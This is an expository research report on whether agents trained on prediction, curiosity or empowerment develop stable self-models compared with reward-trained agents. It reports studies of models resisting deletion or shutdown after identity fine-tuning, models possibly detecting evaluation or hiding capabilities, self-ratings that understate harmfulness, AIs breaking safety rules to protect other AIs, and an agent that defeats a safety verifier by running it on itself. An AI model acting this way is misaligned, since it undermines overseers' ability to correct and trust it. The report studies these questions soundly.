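# Whether agents trained to predict or to keep control of their surroundings form stable self-models, compared with agents trained on reward

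## What a self-model is, and how the training signals differ

A self-model is a system's internal representation of what it causes, how it will act, or what kind of system it is. Some roboticists deliberately build one in, as a learned model of the robot's own body. Most artificial agents are given no such component, so any self-model they have develops through training. An engineer may score the agent on a task, or the agent may learn without an outside score, by predicting what it will observe next or by seeking situations where its own actions make the most difference. It is an open question whether training without an outside score produces a lasting self-model, and how training with a score compares.

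Alignment researchers, who work on keeping AI systems to the aims that people intend for them, hope that people could ask a system about itself and learn something true. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility for models with reliable access to their own internal states. Present systems mostly fall short of this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, attributes unreliable self-explanations to training for fluent, knowledgeable text, though it also cites studies in which training for introspection made the reports more faithful. Commitments require even more than reports do. A system that agrees never to copy its own weights is predicting how it will act in settings it has not yet met, and the prediction is worth little unless something inside the system tracks how it behaves from one setting to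 the next.

The worry is that a system with a lasting self-model has something to protect. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open-weight language models on short dialogues that state only what the word "I" refers to. In one version "I" meant the file of weights, and in others it meant the running process, the model family, the objective or the preferences. They filtered out anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment. In the test scenarios, a maintainer proposed to end one of these five things. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning, and models trained to identify with the running process rejected its termination 52 points more often. The rise for the objective was only 8 points. Resistance to losing the things a model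 was not trained to identify with fell in 14 of 20 comparisons, so the fine-tuning redirected resistance more than it raised it.

These results come from multiple-choice answers to hypothetical scenarios, with one training run per version, and no model had access to its own weights. The models were also given their self-concept through supervised text. The experiment therefore suggests what a self-model might do once a system has one, but doesn't show which kind of training would produce it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a related danger: a model with a more detailed sense of itself may be better at inferring when it is being evaluated, or at hiding what it can do.

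### Causation, policy and character

Writers use "self-model" for at least three things. The simplest is a self-model of causation, which represents what the agent itself caused. *From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) studies a small recurrent network that receives a four-channel signal and predicts its next values. The network's action adds something to one channel and doesn't affect the other three. To predict the affected channel well, the network has to separate its own contribution from what would have happened anyway.

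An agent's policy is the rule, learned or otherwise, that takes it from situations to actions, and a self-model of policy represents what the agent will do next. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) test this kind of self-model by asking language models about their own behaviour and checking the answers against what the models do. In one example, they inserted a short misleading statement into an arithmetic problem whose answer is 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When asked separately whether the edit would change their answer, both models replied that it would not. Both are commercial models trained on several signals, so the failure cannot be attributed to any one signal.

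A self-model of character, such as "I am this kind of system", is broader still. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. Such training can make a model harmful even in conversations unrelated to trivia. The altered models also rated themselves as harmful, averaging 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, although they had not been shown examples of their own bad behaviour. The unaltered models rated themselves close to zero.

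A system can have one of these without the others. Ye's network has essentially no character, and a language model can describe its general dispositions fairly well but mispredict its next answer. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) defines a self-model by its function, as whatever takes a description of an intervention on the system and predicts the consequences, so it doesn't have to be a separate module. The real test is whether it can predict the effects of interventions that the system has never undergone.

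### What counts as a self-representation

Ye sets three conditions, which are a reasonable standard well beyond small networks. First, the representation must be causal, meaning that it improves the prediction of observations the system itself causes. Ye measures this with agency gain, the drop in prediction error when a model receives its own action as an input. Second, the representation must be readable from the internal state. Third, it must persist under the system's own dynamics, without continuing outside supervision. For an agent that acts, it seems fair to widen the causal condition from prediction to control, so that removing the representation should make the agent's behaviour worse.

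Researchers usually check whether a variable can be read from a network's internal activity by training a probe, a small classifier, on that activity. If the variable is whether the network is acting, for example, they record the activity at many moments, label each moment "acting" or "quiet", fit a linear classifier to some of the moments and test it on the rest. Accuracy well above chance means that the activity carries the information in an easily extracted form, but not that the network uses it.

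One of Ye's experiments shows why the persistence condition is needed as well as readability. Ye trained two versions of the network, one whose actions depended on its own internal state and one whose actions were random noise with matching statistics. An extra training signal made both encode whether they were acting, and a classifier could read this with 95.3% accuracy in the first version and 91.9% in the second. Ye then removed the extra signal, froze the weights and ran both for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was still 94.9% in the version that controlled its actions, but fell to 53.9%, close to chance, in the other.

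A language model's statements about itself are not enough to measure its self-model. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a self-report introspection only if it matches the model's behaviour and arises from the same internal process that produces the behaviour. Most tests check only the first condition. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well on their benchmark through internal access, cues in the prompt or general knowledge of how language models behave, and that the benchmark does not separate these. They do correct for constant guessing. A model whose answers change on 5% of edits could reach 95% accuracy by always predicting "no change", so they credit only accuracy above what such a rule would achieve.

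### Why "stable" has to include change

In this report, a stable self-model is one that survives a change of task, context or training signal, but updates when the system itself changes. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, rely almost entirely on the first condition, and they argue for it well. They reason that the robot is the one thing common to all its tasks, so the part of its controller that changes least between tasks is the best candidate for a self. They found such a part in simulated robots that cycled through learning to walk, wiggle and bob. Damaging this subnetwork hurt performance on a new behaviour more than damaging a task-related one.

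But the floor and gravity are also common to all of those tasks, and a subnetwork that encoded them would look just as constant. Changing the body would show whether the constant part changes with it. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues leave that test for later work on robots whose bodies people repair, extend or reconfigure. A useful self-model has to change with the body, since a robot that has lost a foot shouldn't still plan with four.

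The problem is clearer in language models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that a model's self-descriptions stay much the same when the question is repeated, agree with those of other models, and predict other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own. This is what one would expect if the models had learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them. The paper also points out that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. A stereotype can be very stable without being sensitive to the particular system it is supposed to describe.

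A self-model can also update later or earlier than the behaviour it describes. Atkinson and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters to choose between products on behalf of fictional characters, each with hidden numerical preferences. They supervised only the choices, not the model's reports about them. Early in training, the choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but the reported preferences correlated with the choices at only 0.25. By a later checkpoint, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models in the same family, trained on the same task, learned the choices well enough, but their reports never caught up.

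The opposite happened when Vaugrante and colleagues retrained their harmful trivia models on correct answers. Average self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The gap comes from the two smaller versions of GPT-4.1, which rated themselves as less harmful than they were. The full-size model returned close to its starting behaviour. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because measured harmfulness uses the worst of ten responses to each prompt, while the self-rating is an average. Still, anyone who used the smaller models' self-ratings to monitor safety would have judged them safe too early.

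### The training signals

The simplest signal is a prediction loss, an error that training reduces. If o is what the system observes and ô is what it predicted, then

loss = ‖oₜ₊₁ − ôₜ₊₁‖²

and for text, where the system gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability p,

loss = −log p(next token, given the text so far).

Nothing in either formula requires the system to act. The remaining signals do, because they depend on the situations that an agent brings about. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, write the standard curiosity reward as

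r = ‖g(sₜ₊₁) − F(g(sₜ), aₜ)‖

where s is the state of the environment, a the action, g a way of summarising the state, and F a model that predicts the next summary. This is a prediction error again, with the opposite sign. The model F learns to make the error small while the agent's behaviour goes where the error is large, and a crude version of such an agent will sit and watch random noise, which it can never predict.

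Empowerment, for a sequence of n actions, is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(a ; sₜ₊ₙ, given sₜ)

where I is mutual information in bits, the amount that the actions reveal about the later state, and the maximum runs over all ways of choosing those actions. The value is high where an agent can reliably reach many different outcomes, and zero where nothing it does matters. Last comes the extrinsic return,

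R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

in which each r is a score from outside for how well the task went and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less.

Here an "extrinsic" signal is one that somebody sets from outside to score a task, and an "intrinsic" signal is one that the agent computes from its own observations, actions and model. Aubret and colleagues, following earlier work, hold that the distinction concerns why the agent acts, not where the reward is physically located. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward as extrinsic if it depends only on state and action, and intrinsic if it also depends on the agent's policy. By that definition, the taste of sugar is an extrinsic reward, although it arises inside the animal, because the animal cannot change what it finds sweet. The definitions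 agree on how to classify empowerment and task scores, which is enough for most comparisons.

The training signal does not determine the learning algorithm. Reinforcement learning, the method by which an agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, works with any reward, including an intrinsic one, so contrasting it with "intrinsic motivation" is a common category mistake. Engineers often add a curiosity bonus to a task score and train on the weighted sum. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 intrinsic objectives, including curiosity and empowerment, with one reinforcement-learning agent, DreamerV3, which learns a predictive model of its world and practises inside it. The intrinsic reward affects this model only indirectly, by changing the agent's behaviour and therefore the experience the model is trained on. The model's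 own loss is the same for every objective. If a self-model formed in such an agent's world model, it would result from training on a prediction loss, using data the agent collected while pursuing the intrinsic reward.

One exception is the agent in *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (2026), which has no outside reward and acts to reduce prediction error. Its behaviour therefore moves towards the predictable, whereas a curious agent's would move away from it.

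Language models are trained on these signals in stages. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in existing text. It can continue a text in almost any voice and has no settled identity as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent through example answers, reinforcement learning on scored outputs, and preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. The common method for preference training is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Hao and Ho use "base model" for the released model before their own fine-tuning, as do Vaugrante and colleagues, so the baselines in both studies are not prediction-only systems.

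### What the comparison mixes up

If a study finds a better self-model in agents trained on prediction or curiosity than in agents trained on task reward, the source of the training signal is only one possible explanation.

Another difference is whether the loop is closed, meaning the system's own actions change the data it learns from. Ye's two networks had the same prediction objective and the same extra signal, but differed in whether their actions depended on their internal state. That difference alone accounted for the gap between 94.9% and 53.9%. A base model learns with the loop open because its training text existed before it did. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers closes the loop and adds an outside score at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show which of the two caused a change. Preference training on a fixed set of answer pairs helps separate them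 because it adds the outside judgment while leaving the loop open.

Differences in the variety of behaviour can also confound comparisons between training signals. Aubret and colleagues claim that a state representation learned from reward depends fully on the task and will not transfer to others. Results from Jhunjhunwala and colleagues suggest that this claim is too strong. All of their robots learned by reinforcement learning, but those that rotated between behaviours developed a large stable subnetwork, while those that practised a single behaviour for equally long did not. Intrinsic drives tend to produce varied behaviour. Moreno-Bote and colleagues show that a simulated four-legged "ant" driven to occupy as many paths through actions and states as it can walks, jumps, turns and spins, while the same ant rewarded for rightward speed ends up only running to the right. If a probe found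 a richer body model in the first ant, we could not tell whether the training signal or the far more varied behaviour was responsible.

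## Theory: what a system trained only to predict can learn about itself

An agent's actions change what it observes next, so an agent that predicts its observations well must account for its own actions. Suppose a camera sits on a motorised mount and a network predicts the next frame. When the mount swings left, everything in view shifts right, and a network that ignores the motor command gets most of the frame wrong. Training that reduces prediction error therefore favours a network that represents what the mount is doing, even though the network is never scored on a task.

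A linear example shows how strong this pressure is. Let the next observation be

o = w + c·a

where w is what would have happened anyway, a is the action (unrelated to w), and c is how strongly the action affects the observation. A predictor that receives the action can subtract its effect. A predictor that doesn't can at best allow for the average effect, and its expected squared error is higher by

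c² · Var(a)

where Var(a) is the variance left in the action once the predictor has used everything it has already observed. This is the agency gain for the linear case. It is zero if actions never reach the observations. Less obviously, it is also zero if the predictor can work out the action from the context. A robot that always turns left at a red wall can learn that red walls slide to the right, and predict perfectly without representing its own turning. So a closed loop isn't quite enough, and the actions also have to vary in ways that the visible situation doesn't reveal. A base model's training lacks even the closed loop.

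To predict more than one frame ahead, a system needs a self-model of its policy as well as a copy of its current action. The frame two steps from now depends on a motor command that the system hasn't issued yet, so it has to predict what it will do.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give this argument a mathematical form. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans for the most reward. AIXI predicts only its environment and treats itself as standing outside it. The new agent considers "universes" instead, where each universe λ is a complete hypothesis about how the world behaves and how the agent behaves in it. After a history h of actions and observations, the agent predicts its own next action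 a as

ρ(a | h) = Σ w(λ | h) · λ(a | h)

where w(λ | h) is the current weight of universe λ, and the sum runs over all the universes it considers. Meulemans and colleagues call this the self-model. A similar average predicts the next observation, given the action. After each action, the agent multiplies every universe's weight by the probability which that universe gave to the action, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. It then does the same with the observation that follows. The agent therefore learns about itself just as it learns about everything else, by shifting weight to the hypotheses that predicted well.

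If the true universe starts with any positive weight w, the agent's predictions of both actions and observations converge on the truth with probability one. The total excess prediction loss over the agent's whole life is at most −log w on average, which is 10 bits for a starting weight of 1/1024. Neither result requires the agent or its world to stay the same. The true universe can include the agent's own learning, so the self-model can follow the agent as it changes, as a stable self-model should.

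These agents choose actions to maximise reward, so the theory doesn't describe a system trained only to predict. But the convergence theorem holds for any policy, and the self-model's accuracy doesn't depend on reward. The ideal planner searches over all possible policies using only its environment model, and its self-model converges on whatever policy results. A simpler version also learns its self-model by prediction, but uses it to choose actions. It looks one step ahead and scores each action by the immediate reward plus the return expected if the agent then behaves as its self-model predicts.

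The assumptions are demanding. The main one, called the "grain of truth", is that the true universe has positive weight. This is demanding because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its own hypotheses and weights. Wyeth and Hutter, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), study a similar agent that fails the requirement. Its planning is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes its own behaviour. They find it hard to prove anything useful about how well such an agent predicts its actions, and analyse the worst case by treating the actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

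Meulemans and colleagues get round this with an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. It can randomise its answer where a definite one would contradict itself. They prove that a suitable oracle exists, but the resulting agents are incomputable, and they expect practical approximations such as neural networks to violate the grain of truth. Agents that predict one another must also share the same oracle. The theory also assumes a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every possible history keeps some probability, including histories in which the agent takes actions it doesn't expect to take. Otherwise the agent could not work out what would follow from those actions. This assumption is easy to satisfy, for example by having the agent give some probability to a universe in which everything happens at random.

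Even under these conditions, convergence applies only to the history the agent actually experiences. An agent might start out assigning a high probability to the idea that any departure from its usual policy means it lives in a universe with terrible rewards. It would then never depart from that policy, so it would never collect evidence against this belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some starting probabilities make that policy the agent's best response. Such an agent could predict its own behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently, which is what a useful self-model most needs to get right.

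### Acting on other agents' records

Most predictors learn from records that other agents produced, such as driving logs, chess games or the web. Engineers can turn a predictor into an agent by having it do whatever it predicts an expert would do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can fail even if the predictor is perfect.

In their example there are two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The predictor sees many records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but never sees what the expert knew. Suppose the expert opens box 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prize is there is

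P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

and this is correct, because the expert's choice reveals what the expert knew.

When the predictor has to choose, it picks a box at random, say box 1, because it has seen the expert open each box half the time. If it adds this choice to its history and applies the same formula, it again gets a probability of 1. It would also get 1 if it picked box 2. But the choice was random, so the true probability is ½. The system has treated its own output as evidence about something it never observed, an error researchers call an auto-suggestive delusion.

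To avoid the error, the system has to treat its choice as an intervention. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a lawn sprinkler. The season affects how long people run their sprinklers, so a farmer who sees one running learns something about the season. A farmer who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season, and the calculation should drop the link between the two. The standard notation for setting a variable in this way is do(·). In the box problem, do(open 1) leaves the probability of the prize being in box 1 at ½, so

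P(find prize | do(open 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

In longer tasks the delusion can outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a five-armed gambling problem in which the best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a predictor picks arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any other arm, to a third. But if the predictor also counts its own pick as evidence, the pick multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The odds therefore double, and the predictor becomes more confident in an arm that has just failed. In three sample runs of twenty rounds, the version that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm twice. The version that treated its picks as interventions was mostly playing the best arm by the end of all three runs.

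The predictor lacks a self-model of causation, meaning a representation of which events in its history it produced itself. Ortega and colleagues compare the remedy to the brain's action copy, which signals to the sensory system which movements are the body's own and may be why people can't tickle themselves.

An agent's own action can sometimes be good evidence of what another agent will do. Meulemans and colleagues consider an agent playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent treats its choice as an intervention, it assumes the copy cooperates with the same probability q whatever it chooses. Cooperating is then worth 2q and defecting 1 + 2q, so defecting always looks better. But the copy runs the same program and will make the same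 choice, so the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues design each agent to count its own actions as evidence.

The two analyses are compatible. Both depend on whether a correlation still holds when the system itself is acting. It holds between copies because one program produces both choices, but it breaks in the box problem because the expert knew where the prize was and the imitator doesn't. To tell these cases apart, a system needs some knowledge of where its own choices come from.

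### How a predictor can learn that it is the one acting

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The agent picks an action, and then an expert who knows the hidden facts reveals what they would have done. The agent's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action. An agent trained this way learns to treat its past actions as interventions, but the method needs an expert throughout training. Recorded demonstrations don't show what the expert would have done after the agent made a different move, and Ortega and colleagues left learning from such records as an open problem.

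*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system trained on prediction alone can instead learn in a closed loop, from the results of its own actions. Suppose the predictor opens boxes at random a thousand times and trains on what it finds. About half the boxes will contain frogs, so ordinary prediction gives the correct probability of ½, without an expert or special treatment of actions.

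The loop corrects the model only if the world supplies the results. If the model writes both the choice and the result, it will write "prize" every time and learn nothing new. This is the case covered by Ortega and colleagues' warning that a language model retrained on a web full of its own text will only confirm its delusions.

A predictor trained on a mix of the two kinds of record can directly lower its loss by representing itself. Suppose half of the training games are the expert's and half are the predictor's own. A predictor that can't distinguish them will give the prize a probability of ¾, which is wrong for both. One that can will give 1 for the expert and ½ for itself, which lowers its average loss from 0.81 to 0.5 bits per game. So a predictive objective can favour a representation of "I am the one acting", provided that the data include the system's own actions with real outcomes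 and the input shows whose actions they are.

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining with a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the task of opening a padlock with fifteen binary switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had a new random setting that only the expert demonstrators knew. After training on expert games, the model predicted that the lock would open as soon as it had flipped the last switches, as the lock always had for the experts. Retraining on its own attempts, with failures labelled as failures, made the model much better at predicting the results of its own actions, cutting the measure of delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened hardly changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%.

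### Mistaking oneself for an average player

A predictor can also be wrong about its own future choices. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and illustrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. The best plan is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and starting with a diamond but later choosing a heart always loses.

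Suppose a predictor learns from players who choose at random. After a first diamond, a random player completes the set with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. After a first heart, the player wins with probability ½. To turn the predictor into an agent, we ask it what a winning player would do first:

P(diamond first | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = 1/3.

The agent opens with a heart two times out of three, although the diamond is better. If it opened with a diamond, it would play two more, because every winning game that starts with a diamond continues that way, and it would be certain to win. But the agent lacks a self-model of policy, so its model gives a diamond start a ¼ chance of winning, which is correct for random players but not for the agent.

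Douglas and colleagues represent retraining as collecting the agent's own games, keeping only the wins, and training on those. Let d be the probability that the agent opens with a diamond. It now wins every game that starts with a diamond and half of those that start with a heart, so among its winning games the share that start with a diamond is

d′ = d / (d + ½(1 − d)).

Starting from 1/3, the probability of a diamond rises to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Each round multiplies the odds of a diamond by the ratio of the two winning chances, 1 to 1/2, so the odds double from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1.

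| Rounds of retraining | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that the process converges to an optimal policy in any game that has finitely many states, actions and rounds and ends in a win or a loss, as long as the starting policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

This procedure both corrects the agent's self-model and selects for winning. Suppose the agent instead trains on all of its games, including the losses. A third of them start with a diamond, and it wins all of those, so one round of plain prediction corrects its estimate of winning after a diamond from ¼ to 1. But the probability of opening with a diamond stays at 1/3, because that is an accurate prediction of how the agent plays, and further rounds would not change it apart from sampling noise. Training has corrected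 the self-model without improving the agent's play. Shifting the choice towards diamonds requires selecting for winning, either by discarding the losing games or by prompting the model for a winning game again.

Selection also caused the self-model's original error. A predictor that only continued the records would play at random, so ¼ would be the correct estimate for it. Asking it to win made the estimate wrong by creating an agent unlike those in the data. The error recurs on a smaller scale in each round. After the first retraining, the model predicts a diamond opening with probability ½, but if we ask it to win, it opens with a diamond 2/3 of the time. Its self-model lags one round behind its behaviour, although the gap eventually closes as the odds grow.

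### Whether the selection is a reward

The training loss in the card game is an ordinary prediction loss throughout, but describing the system as trained only to predict leaves out how the data reached it.

When a model is trained to predict only won games, someone outside the system has decided what counts as a win and therefore which games the model sees. Keeping only the wins reweights the probability of each choice in proportion to its chance of winning. The first gradient step on the kept games points in the same direction as a standard reinforcement-learning step on the win rate. By the definitions used here, this selection is an extrinsic reward that acts through the data. The selection would follow an intrinsic objective if the system instead kept the episodes in which its own actions had most affected its later observations.

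Douglas and colleagues' experiment with noughts and crosses shows how easily selection enters a predictive set-up. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games, asked it for winning play against a random opponent, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the resulting games. They scored the model on games in which it moved first, counting a draw as half a win. Without being asked to win, it scored 0.57 before fine-tuning and 0.73 after one round, because it had learned the play that the request produced. When asked to win, it improved from 0.71 to 0.83 over two rounds. The measured gap between its requested and unrequested play fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63, so this experiment doesn't show the self-model catching up, which the theory guarantees only in the limit.

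### A predictor with no goals of its own

If a predictor becomes an agent when its outputs affect its later inputs and it is selected for success, a safety researcher might prefer to avoid both conditions. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system meant to do this in 2025, called Scientist AI. *AI Safety* (2026) describes its core as a powerful but non-agentic Predictor, which estimates the likelihood of events and the consequences of proposed actions. If a separate AI agent proposes to deploy a software patch, the Predictor could estimate the chance of harm before anyone approves it.

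Two features of the training are meant to prevent the system from acquiring goals. In "consequence-invariant" training, the training signal does not depend on an answer's effects on the world. "Epistemic contextualisation" means, roughly, that the training data present a sentence as somebody's claim, not automatically as a fact or an example to imitate. *AI Safety* suggests that imitating human drives could explain some misbehaviour in current models, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems.

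The newest version of the argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), concerns a Predictor trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each statement given the data. It argues that such a system can honestly predict agents and their actions without being an agent that selects its outputs to achieve something. The box problem gives this some support, because the predictor there went wrong only when it stopped watching the expert and began to choose for itself. A Predictor could still represent itself as one more system in the world without using that knowledge to pursue anything. The paper limits its claim to agency that arises inside the Predictor, and accepts that people could still build the Predictor into an agentic system.

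A harder problem is that a prediction can affect whether it comes true, because people act on it. Suppose a patch has a 20% chance of failing, which extra checks would cut to 5%, and the operators run the checks only if the forecast is above 10%. If the Predictor forecasts more than 10%, the operators run the checks and the true chance is 5%. If it forecasts 10% or less, they skip the checks and the true chance is 20%, so no single number it could give would be correct.

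*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves an extreme version of this. For any procedure that examines an agent and always returns a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", one can construct an agent that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite, making a harmless request if the verdict is "unsafe" and a dangerous one if it is "safe". The procedure is wrong about this agent on every input. The result guarantees only that some such agent exists, and the agent has to be able to compute the verdict on itself. The paper argues that restricting the procedure to agents on which it works only moves the problem to identifying those agents. That is a fair objection if the goal is a guarantee for all agents, but a predictor could still be reliable about the many systems that never learn its verdict.

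Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate. Suppose lenders refuse credit to any firm whose forecast chance of failure is above 50%, and the firm fails 90% of the time without credit and 10% of the time with it. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would then both be accurate, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them, even though the choice largely determines whether the firm survives. Consequence-invariant training should remove any pressure to favour the forecast with the more convenient effect, but it doesn't determine which one to give.

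Conditional questions avoid much of this problem. "10% with credit, 90% without" is correct whatever the lenders do, just as "5% with checks, 20% without" is correct for the patch. But if someone asks the Predictor only whether the firm will fail, and will act on the answer, the Predictor must account for the effects of its own answer to forecast reliably. It therefore needs a self-model that includes what its answers cause, even if it has no goals.

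## Theory: what empowerment and surprise reduction assume about the self

A predictor needs to represent the effects of its outputs only when people act on them. An agent that seeks empowerment must represent the effects of its actions for every choice, because the quantity it maximises measures what those actions can cause. Such an agent also tends to stay alive without anyone telling it to. Whether this shows that it has a self-model depends on what its designers put into the empowerment calculation.

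### Empowerment on a grid

Let A be a sequence of n actions, and S what the agent's sensors read when the sequence ends. The agent's n-step empowerment, the largest possible mutual information between A and S, is a difference between two uncertainties:

Eₙ = max over p(A) of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

where p(A) is a probability distribution over action sequences, H(S) is the uncertainty about the later reading, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions.

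In a simple example, an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay put, and its only sensor reports its position. Nothing is random, so H(S | A) is zero, and H(S) is greatest when every reachable cell is equally likely. With N reachable cells, empowerment is therefore log₂ N. In the middle of an open floor, the five actions lead to five cells, which gives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit walls and leave the agent where it is, so it can reach only three cells and has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A dead agent ends up in the same place whatever it tries to do, so it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

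An agent has 25 possible action sequences over two steps, but on an open floor they lead to only 13 cells, because many sequences end in the same place, such as north then east and east then north.

| Position | Cells in one step | Bits | Cells in two steps | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Against a wall | 4 | 2.00 | 9 | 3.17 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |
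| Dead | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest empowerment will leave the corner for the open floor. Entering a deadly cell would leave it with zero bits of empowerment, so it will go elsewhere as long as some alternative leaves it any control, even without a penalty for dying. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death in their introduction to the subject, *Empowerment*.

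But an agent bolted to the floor has zero empowerment, just as a dead one does, even if its position sensor still works. The drive to maximize empowerment therefore protects the agent's control, but gives it no reason to prefer paralysis to death.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, tested the drive in a Minecraft-like block world. The agent had twelve possible actions each turn. For each one, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions, counted the different positions they led to, and chose the action with the highest count. In one world, a stream of lava, which was deadly to touch, cut the agent off from most of the land. The agent usually took a block of earth from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side.

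In another world, lava spread over the surface every fifth turn. The agent most often built a small island and stood on it. In other runs it dug a cave and sealed the entrance, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. All runs began identically, and the differences came from random sampling. The agent survived every one of about 50 trials. Salge and colleagues accept that a large penalty for touching lava would also have kept it alive, but that penalty would have given it no reason to dig tunnels or build bridges.

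### From self-preservation to a self-model

The agent did not learn anything in these simulations. The designers gave it an exact model of the world, including its own position, and a list of the commands that counted as its actions. They chose position as the only sensor reading that mattered and made movement commands stop working after contact with lava. Because the designers supplied the boundary between the agent and the world, the agent's survival can't be evidence that it discovered that boundary.

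What the agent protects depends on its inputs. Salge and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which the agents' sensors measured how many other agents were nearby. The agents stayed in clusters because an isolated agent could do little to change its sensor reading.

This calculation treats even the agent's body as part of the world, because legs and wings, like the ground and the air, are part of the channel between commands and sensors. In another of the 2014 experiments, the same controller ran three different bodies, and only the model of what each command would do differed. The flying agent cleared blocks out of its way, the climbing agent built staircases, and the agent that could neither fly nor climb mostly stayed where it was, because it could not have climbed out of a hole it had dug.

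The agent that stayed put also shows that empowerment doesn't require an agent to model its own policy. Its score included the underground positions it could reach by digging, although it hardly ever dug. Empowerment is a maximum over everything the agent could do, so what the agent is likely to do doesn't affect the score.

An agent that has to learn its empowerment comes closer to having a self-model. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a method in which a second network looks at the states before and after each step, s and s′, and predicts which action the agent took. If q is the probability it gives to the correct action, and π is the probability with which the agent chose that action, the reward is

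r = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s).

On average, this reward is never higher than the true empowerment. Suppose the grid agent chooses among its five actions at random. On an open floor, the network can always identify the action, so the average reward is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, it can't distinguish staying from the two blocked moves, so q is 1/3 for each of these and the average falls to 1.37 bits. The true empowerment there is 1.58 bits, which the agent can reach by choosing those three actions less often.

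The second network represents what the agent's actions do to the world, so it is a self-model of causation. But it learns this through a predictive objective, and the empowerment reward affects it only indirectly, as with DreamerV3's world model. The designer still labels the actions.

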